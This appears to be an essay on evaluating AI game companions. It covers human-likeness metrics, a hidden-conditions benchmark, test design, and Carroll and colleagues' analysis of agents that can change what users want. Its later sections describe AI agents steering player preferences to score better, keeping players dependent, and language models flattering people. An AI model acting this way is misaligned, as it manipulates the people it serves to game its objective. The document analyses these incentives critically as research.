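Another way to check an agent is to see whether it behaves as people do. A practical advantage is that game companies already have enormous records of human play. In *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024) used more than 100,000 games of *Bleeding Edge*, an Xbox game in which two teams of four fight over power cells.

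Sharma and colleagues described behaviour in terms of "task-sets", each with one condition for when a player has the opportunity to do something and another for when she has done it. For example, a player has the opportunity to run from a healthy enemy when the nearest enemy is within a certain distance and has more than half its health left. She takes the opportunity if she then moves away. They counted how often players took such opportunities and used the counts to place each player on three scales: fighting or fleeing, exploring or heading straight for a target, and playing alone or with others.

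They then trained an agent on about 7,900 hours of recorded play to predict a player's next controller input, and used it to generate 600 one-minute stretches of play. The agent played alone about 70 per cent of the time. People playing a character called Daemon did so about 44 per cent of the time and spent the rest with allies. People also differed a good deal in how readily they fought, whereas the agent nearly always fled.

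The finding about playing alone suggests that copying human players may not produce a good teammate. The finding about variety is weaker than it looks. For Daemon, the researchers compared 123 people, each averaged over at least three games, with 116 short runs of a single trained model. Different people would be expected to vary more than one model does.

Sharma and colleagues use "alignment" to mean that an agent behaves like people in general, which does not show that it does what the player it is supposed to help wants. A teammate could stay near its allies exactly 56 per cent of the time, as people do, and still be somewhere else whenever this player needed cover. There is also no single human pattern to match. Of 23 people who had played at least three games with each of two characters, 11 changed from mostly fighting to mostly fleeing, or the reverse, when they changed character.

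The two-part description could still help a tester check whether an agent serves the player. For example, she could define an opportunity to give cover as a moment when the player is under fire and the teammate is within range, then count how often the teammate gave cover. She would also need to know whether the player wanted cover at those moments, which the records don't contain.

### Checking what the player left unsaid

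A tester can check directly whether an agent met unstated conditions if someone writes the conditions down in advance and hides them from the agent. The benchmark *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) does this for everyday tasks on a simulated iPhone.

In one of its 205 scenarios, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can both listen to a podcast with one earbud each. If the sound stays in stereo, each person hears only one channel, so the agent should switch to mono. It should also centre the balance, which is set far to one side, and restart the podcast, because switching to mono pauses it. The user mentions none of this, but the agent can discover all of it by looking at the phone's settings. The agent passes only if it meets every condition.

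The best of the 16 language models tested, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. On average, it met 72.7 per cent of a scenario's conditions, so it often did most of what the user wanted but missed something. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures and found that a common cause was the agent acting without first looking for relevant information.

The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, which removed the easy cases and the impossible ones. The 48.3 per cent therefore doesn't mean that agents miss what people leave unsaid about half the time. The researchers also wrote the hidden conditions themselves. Two other experts had to agree that each condition was reasonable, but no actual user said she wanted it. The agents couldn't ask questions, and a language model simulated the phone. The score also doesn't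 cover models released since.

For games, the method is more useful than the score. A condition such as "don't fire first" is easy to check in a record of the match, because the game stores the time of every shot. A tester could ask players beforehand which conditions they care about, put them in situations where those conditions matter, and count how often the teammate respects them. Counting is hard, though, because a condition may lapse. A player who wanted silence while she crept up to a house may want covering fire as soon as someone spots her, and a tester working from a fixed list would count the first helpful shot as a failure.

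### What a sound test would contain

In a test, players should choose their own goals, and the level should make several goals worth pursuing. If only one goal leads to a win, as only one style did in *Avian*, an agent that always assumes that goal will appear to recognize what players want. The level must also allow players to have no goal for a while. Otherwise, the tester will have to assign them one and then judge the agent against it.

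Players should switch goals for their own reasons. A tester can make a switch more likely without ordering it, for example by having a ghost wander into a dead end near the shepherd while she is chasing another. Some players will ignore the nearby ghost, and the tester needs those cases too, because they show whether the dog runs off after a target the player never chose.

A confident claim requires many switches. To be 95 per cent sure that her agent mishandles fewer than one switch in twenty, a developer has to observe 59 switches without a failure, assuming they are independent, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At four switches per level, that is fifteen levels. One person's switches tend to resemble each other, so it would be better to collect them from many players than from one.

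The tester could combine two methods to find out what players wanted without interrupting them. During play, a button like the one in the larger *Hanabi* study lets players flag a bad move with almost no effort, though it catches only the moves they notice. Straight after the level, each player could watch a recording and mark where her target changed, where she had none, and what else she cared about at the time. She should do this before she learns what the agent guessed, because that might influence her memory. A second group could play without the button or any warning that a review would follow. If they play differently, the button or the warning is changing how people play.

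With those marks, the tester can score each step against the goal the player held at that step. The tester should score the steps just after a switch separately from the others, and count both false alarms and missed changes. The tester should leave out any steps where the player can't say what she wanted, and report how many there were. The same players should also play with a skilled human partner and with a version of the agent that assumes a fixed goal, the comparison missing from the CAPIR study.

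## What if the agent's help changes what the player wants?

If the shepherd loses interest in ghost A and the dog follows her to B, the dog has tracked a change in her intent. But the dog can also cause that change by standing in her way until she gives up on A and turns to B. The turn-by-turn loss described earlier penalises the turns spent blocking her. Once she wants B, though, a helpful dog gets the same score whether or not it caused the change.

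A change of target matters for one level at most, but help could also change a longer-lasting preference. For example, a player who enjoyed working out puzzles might get so used to a companion's answers that she stops wanting to solve them herself.

### Preferences that the agent can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has states and actions as before, plus a set of "cognitive states", written θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood, and each one has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function

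T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

gives the probability of the next game state and the next cognitive state together, so the agent's action aₜ can affect both. CAPIR's switching matrix also lets the player change, but the probability of a switch is the same whatever the dog does. In an assistance game, θ never changes at all.

To decide whether an agent has influenced someone, Carroll and colleagues compare what happens to the person's preferences, θ, with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing throughout. By this definition, an agent doesn't influence a player who tires of puzzles on her own, but it does influence her if it keeps her from tiring of them, even though her preference stays the same.

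The same action can score differently under two cognitive states. A designer could treat the cognitive state, θ, as part of the game state, but would still have to decide which θ to use for scoring. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

### Three puzzles and two preferences

Suppose a player faces three puzzles in a row, with a companion that can stay out, give a hint or solve the puzzle for her. She starts out liking to solve puzzles herself. After any help, she cares more about finishing for the rest of the session. Without help, her preference doesn't change. These invented scores show how much she values each action under each preference:

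| What the companion does | If she likes solving | If she likes finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 3 | 0 |
| Gives a hint | 1 | 2 |
| Solves the puzzle | 0 | 6 |

The best plan depends on whether we score plans by the preference the player starts with, the one she has at each puzzle, or the one she ends up with.

| Plan | Initial preference | Current preference | Final preference |
|---|---|---|---|
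| Stay out of all three | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Give a hint, then solve two | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Solve all three | 0 | 12 | 18 |

If the companion follows her initial preference, it should stay out. If it follows her final preference, it should solve everything from the start, because she will end up glad that it did. If it follows her current preference, it should open with a hint, which changes what she wants at the smallest loss of points. The hint scores 2 points less than staying out, but each later puzzle then earns 6 points instead of 3.

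With only one puzzle, giving the hint would not score higher under her current preference, but with two it does, by 7 points to 6. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first after switching. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, then judging by current preferences favours the change whenever the agent plans far enough ahead.

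### Eight ways to judge the help

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding what an agent should do when preferences can change. The table applies them to the three puzzles.

| Rule | Which preference does the scoring | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one she has at each moment | Hint, then solve |
| Final reward | The one she ends up with | Solve all three |
| Initial reward | The one she starts with | Stay out |
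| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the agent | Stay out |
| Constrained real-time | The current one, but the agent may not alter how her preferences develop | Stay out |
| Myopic | The current one, counting only the puzzle in hand | Stay out |
| Privileged | One that the designer picks | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each of which must find the plan at least as good as no agent | Stay out |

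The final-reward rule allows the agent the most freedom, because it ignores any objections the player had earlier. Even if there is only one puzzle, the companion would solve it under this rule, because that scores 6 rather than 3. Using ratings that people give after a game comes close to applying this rule. Carroll and colleagues say that the usual way of training language models on human ratings is also close to it, and suggest that this may help explain why such models flatter people.

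Five rules stop the companion from solving these puzzles, but each has other problems. Judging the companion by the player's initial preference can lock her into that preference. If she had started the session wanting only to finish, the companion would go on solving puzzles for her after she had asked to try one herself. This rule also doesn't reliably stop the companion from influencing what she wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is unhappy. Similarly, if a player asks for coaching to reach the top ranks of a competitive game, a companion could get her there and keep her there even after she finds that she dislikes playing at that level.

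The natural-shifts rule lets her preferences develop as they would have anyway, which reduces the lock-in. But it gives no credit for help that improves on that development, and it would also send the poet into poetry. The constrained rule prevents influence by forbidding the agent to change how her preferences develop. That would rule out a tutor meant to interest a student in something new.

A myopic agent can change what a player wants by accident, even though it doesn't plan to. If the solver valued a hint at 4 instead of 1, the companion would give one on the first puzzle and change her preference without having considered that effect. Myopia also makes an agent less helpful. The dog, for example, would have no reason to block a corridor now to set up a kill three turns later.

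ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal ("UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability"). It allows influence as long as every reward function involved rates the plan at least as highly as having no agent. If several plans pass, the agent has to choose one that can't be improved for one preference without making it worse for another. In the puzzle example, the solver rates being left alone 9 and everything else lower, so no other plan passes. If the companion could also carry her tools, and both preferences valued that, it could do so. The rule is safe, but it limits the agent to help that she wouldn't object to under any of the preferences she might come to have.

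The mathematics alone can't determine which rule is right. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist and a digital trainer that can nudge a tired woman into exercising. Both people are glad of it afterwards. The two cases have identical numbers, yet most people would probably object more to the first. The puzzle scores could also describe a timid player who repeats easy levels until a companion coaxes her into harder ones that she comes to love. Five of the eight rules would have the companion stay out, even though she might well wish it had stepped in.

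Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled such questions.

### Steering players and becoming necessary

If some preferences are easier to score well on than others, an agent can earn a good score by changing what the player likes. Carroll and colleagues give an example from *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, where a dish takes three onions and one plate. Each finished dish is worth 25 points, and the player gets up to 1 more point each time she does a job she likes. At first she likes only serving, so a dish is worth 26 points to her. If she liked only handling onions, it would be worth 28, because each dish needs three of them.

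In this model, doing a job makes the player like it more. Her liking for onions is a number between 0 and 1, and each onion she delivers moves it halfway to 1, so three onions take it from 0 to 0.875. A robot that maximises her current or final reward therefore has a reason to block the plates until she gives in and fetches onions. A robot that maximises her initial reward would instead keep her away from the onions, even when delivering one would raise the score, because she might come to like them.

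Carroll and colleagues constructed this case to show what the objectives reward, and ran no experiment. They also assume that delays don't matter. If blocking the plates made the team lose even one dish, the robot would need at least 13 more dishes at 2 extra points each to make up for it. The robot has more incentive to influence the player when doing so loses the team little, as with the hint.

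Goal recognition creates a similar incentive. Suppose a program identifies the goal of 95 per cent of players who fight and 60 per cent of those who explore. If players split evenly, it is right 77.5 per cent of the time. If its hints and rewards draw 80 per cent of them into fighting, it is right 88 per cent of the time, though it is no better at recognising either group's goals. The cooking robot that steered its partner into revealing her recipe had a milder influence, because it was trying to learn what she wanted, not change it. If a designer rewards only correct guesses, the program has no incentive to learn players' goals rather than change them.

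If a developer judges an agent by how many turns it saves, the agent can also score better by keeping the player dependent on it. Suppose a new player needs 60 turns to finish a level alone and 30 with help. Practice would cut her time alone to 40 turns, but she gets no practice if the agent always does the hard part. That agent would keep saving her 30 turns per level, while one that taught her would soon save her only 10.

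Zhu and Ontañón argue that personalisation in general works in both directions, since a shop's recommendations reflect what customers like and also guide what they buy next. Carroll and colleagues cite flattery by language models and clickbait in recommender systems as documented cases of influence that fit their analysis. In games, some steering is deliberate, as when TAEMILE nudged quest-finishers to explore. The idea that an agent would learn to steer players or keep them dependent without anyone intending it is a prediction based on the agent's objective. The tests of CAPIR and AssistanceZero can't confirm or refute it, because they didn't measure what players wanted before and after the agent helped them.

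To tell whether an agent changed what players want, a tester needs a second group who play the same game without it. Measuring one group before and after isn't enough, because players' answers can change anyway. Answers to the gamification questionnaire shifted over six months with no agent involved. If the two groups start alike and end up wanting different things, the agent probably caused the difference. Asking the players again after a few weeks without the agent would show whether the change lasted.

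### How much help do players want?

In September 2024 Sony filed for a patent on an AI-generated "ghost" that helps stuck players. GamesRadar's *Sony worries games have become "very complicated"* describes a phantom version of the player's character that shows her what to do when she asks for help. She can switch the ghost on and off, and choose a mode that focuses on story, combat or exploration, or one that guides her through the whole game. In "Complete mode", the ghost does the task itself and she gets the credit. VGC's *Sony AI patent will see PlayStation games play themselves* points out that there is no evidence Sony plans to use the idea, so people are arguing about a design that players haven't tried.

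Critics object to the purpose of these assistants as much as to their design. Inverse's *AI Assistants Like Project Ava Would Turn Gaming Into A Chore* (2026) argues that a player who finds a game too hard is approaching it the wrong way or needs more practice. It says she should rethink, try another strategy and start again, and that this is what playing means. Inverse objects even more strongly to a stream of tips than to a game that plays itself, because it considers finding out why a plan fails as important as succeeding. Stuff (2026) asks why someone who uses Complete mode is "playing" at all.

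Defenders point to players shut out by difficulty. Sony says in its filing that non-experts often quit when games become very complicated, and that looking up answers online takes time and often turns up little that is relevant. GamesRadar thinks the ghost could greatly improve accessibility, and PC Gamer calls the idea "pretty inoffensive" and less jarring than the PlayStation 5's existing help videos.

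Evidence supports the accessibility argument. *My Zelda Cane* (2023), a study of how blind people play games designed for sighted players, found that sharing the controls or getting help from a spectator let them play games that had been mostly unplayable. Helpers took over tasks such as navigation and visual puzzles, which left blind players with fewer decisions. That can reduce their sense of agency, though how much this matters varies from person to person.

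More practice won't let a blind player see a visual puzzle, so Inverse's main argument doesn't apply to her. Inverse accepts that such a player may need help, but wants the game's own developers to provide it. Its main argument is much stronger for someone who could solve the puzzle in another ten minutes and would enjoy doing so. *God of War Ragnarök*, a Sony game, has drawn complaints because its companions loudly hint at the solution as soon as a puzzle begins, though the same hint might be welcome after half an hour.

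Surveys provide little evidence about any of this. In one commissioned by Microsoft, 79 per cent of 1,500 gamers were open to help from AI "in some form", but GamesRadar notes that there was no explanation of how the respondents were chosen or exactly what they were asked. "Some form" could mean anything from a marker on a map to a program that finishes the game.

In *What Can I Do for You* (Zhang, Zhao and Simeone, 2026), 24 people played a virtual-reality puzzle game where the goal is to push coloured stones onto matching circles to open a door. Each person played in four ways: alone, giving orders to an AI companion, agreeing a plan with it and carrying the plan out together, and watching it do everything. The order varied between participants. The companion reduced their workload, most of all when it did everything. But watching also substantially reduced challenge, autonomy, immersion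 and enjoyment.

This supports one of the critics' points, that less effort doesn't make for a better game. It is weaker evidence against Sony's Complete mode, because participants in the automatic condition watched the companion finish the whole puzzle whether or not they needed help, whereas Sony's player would call the ghost when she was stuck and take back control afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also found that the kind of help people wanted depended on their habits. Players who cared mainly about results liked short, efficient exchanges, while those who played for the story wanted a more expressive companion.

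Unrequested help did badly in a smaller study. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) tested an AI helper called PEARL in a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. Ten people with computer science degrees played one level with PEARL and another with charts of how other players had solved it. By default, PEARL offered advice every time the player drew a new link on the board. Most participants preferred the charts, and at least five minimised PEARL or stopped using it. Four found its explanations useful alongside the charts in some situations, when they had started the exchange themselves.

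PEARL's timing was poor, but participants also found its answers generic and didn't trust it, so the study can't show how they would have responded to better advice at the same moments. Still, both studies support offering help that the player asks for and can refuse.

An off switch gives the player that control, but she will always use it according to what she wants at the time. In the puzzle example, she would leave the companion off at first. Once a hint had changed what she wanted, she would switch it on for every puzzle. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a woman tells an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order a burger. A player might likewise tell a companion never to give away an answer, then demand an answer two hours later.

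Refusing would put her earlier instruction above what she has learned in two hours of being stuck, but giving the answer at once would make that instruction pointless. The companion could remind her of the instruction and ask whether she wants to drop it. The reminder takes a few seconds if she does, and may keep the puzzle from being spoiled if she doesn't.

### When the player isn't the only one who matters

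Designers also want things for the player, and these can conflict with what the player wants. Zhu and Ontañón describe this as a conflict between player autonomy (the freedom to behave as one prefers) and authorial intent (what the designer wants the game to achieve). An author may want the plot to rise to a climax, and a teacher may want students to encounter certain concepts. One program they discuss, the Automated Story Director, lets players act as they like but detects when their actions make the planned story impossible, then plans a new route to the same dramatic effect.

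Players often want a game to change what they want. Someone who buys a horror game has agreed to be frightened, even if she would choose to leave the haunted corridor at any given moment. The agent has good reason to serve the designer's aim if that aim was part of why she chose the game. If the aim benefits only the company, her wishes should count for more. Outlook Respawn's *Sony Patents New AI That Can Beat Difficult Game Levels For You* presents Sony's AI ghost as a way to keep players from leaving, which could benefit both the player and the company. But an agent rewarded when players stay could learn to make them depend on it, and Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial incentives often conflict with users' well-being.

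Players can object to steering only if they know about it. Zhu and Ontañón cite evidence that invisibility, long considered a mark of good interface design, works badly for software that adapts. In the studies they review, more than half of Facebook users didn't know that an algorithm selected their news feed. When another system let people choose the algorithm that made their recommendations, a quarter of them used the option. A game could tell the player that her companion is trying to get her to explore, and let her turn that off. If a nudge stops working once she knows about it, she probably would not have agreed to it.

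When the assistant belongs to the platform, the game's developer also has a stake in how it helps. Sony's ghost would learn from footage of people playing, not from the developer's instructions, so it could give away a puzzle that the designer expected players to solve slowly and had planned the next hour of play around. Inverse argues that developers should decide what help suits their own games. Developers know where the difficulty serves a purpose, but they may have overlooked the players who can't get past it. A workable compromise would let developers mark what the ghost shouldn't spoil and let players override the mark when they can't continue.

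Other players' wishes are harder to accommodate, and research on adapting games to several people at once is at an early stage. Zhu and Ontañón suggest giving the program a model of each player, but it must still decide what to do when their wishes conflict. Suppose two friends share a puzzle room, and one wants the answer while the other wants to work it out. If the companion solves the puzzle by moving the stones, it spoils it for the friend who wanted to work it out. Whispering a hint to the friend who asked does less harm, though she may then finish before the other has time to think.

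ParetoUD could also apply here, with two people in place of one person's possible preferences. The companion would act only if neither friend would be better off without its help. This protects both friends, but it also prevents the companion from giving one friend needed help when the other would be better off without it. Unlike a player and the person she will be after three puzzles, the friends can settle this by talking.
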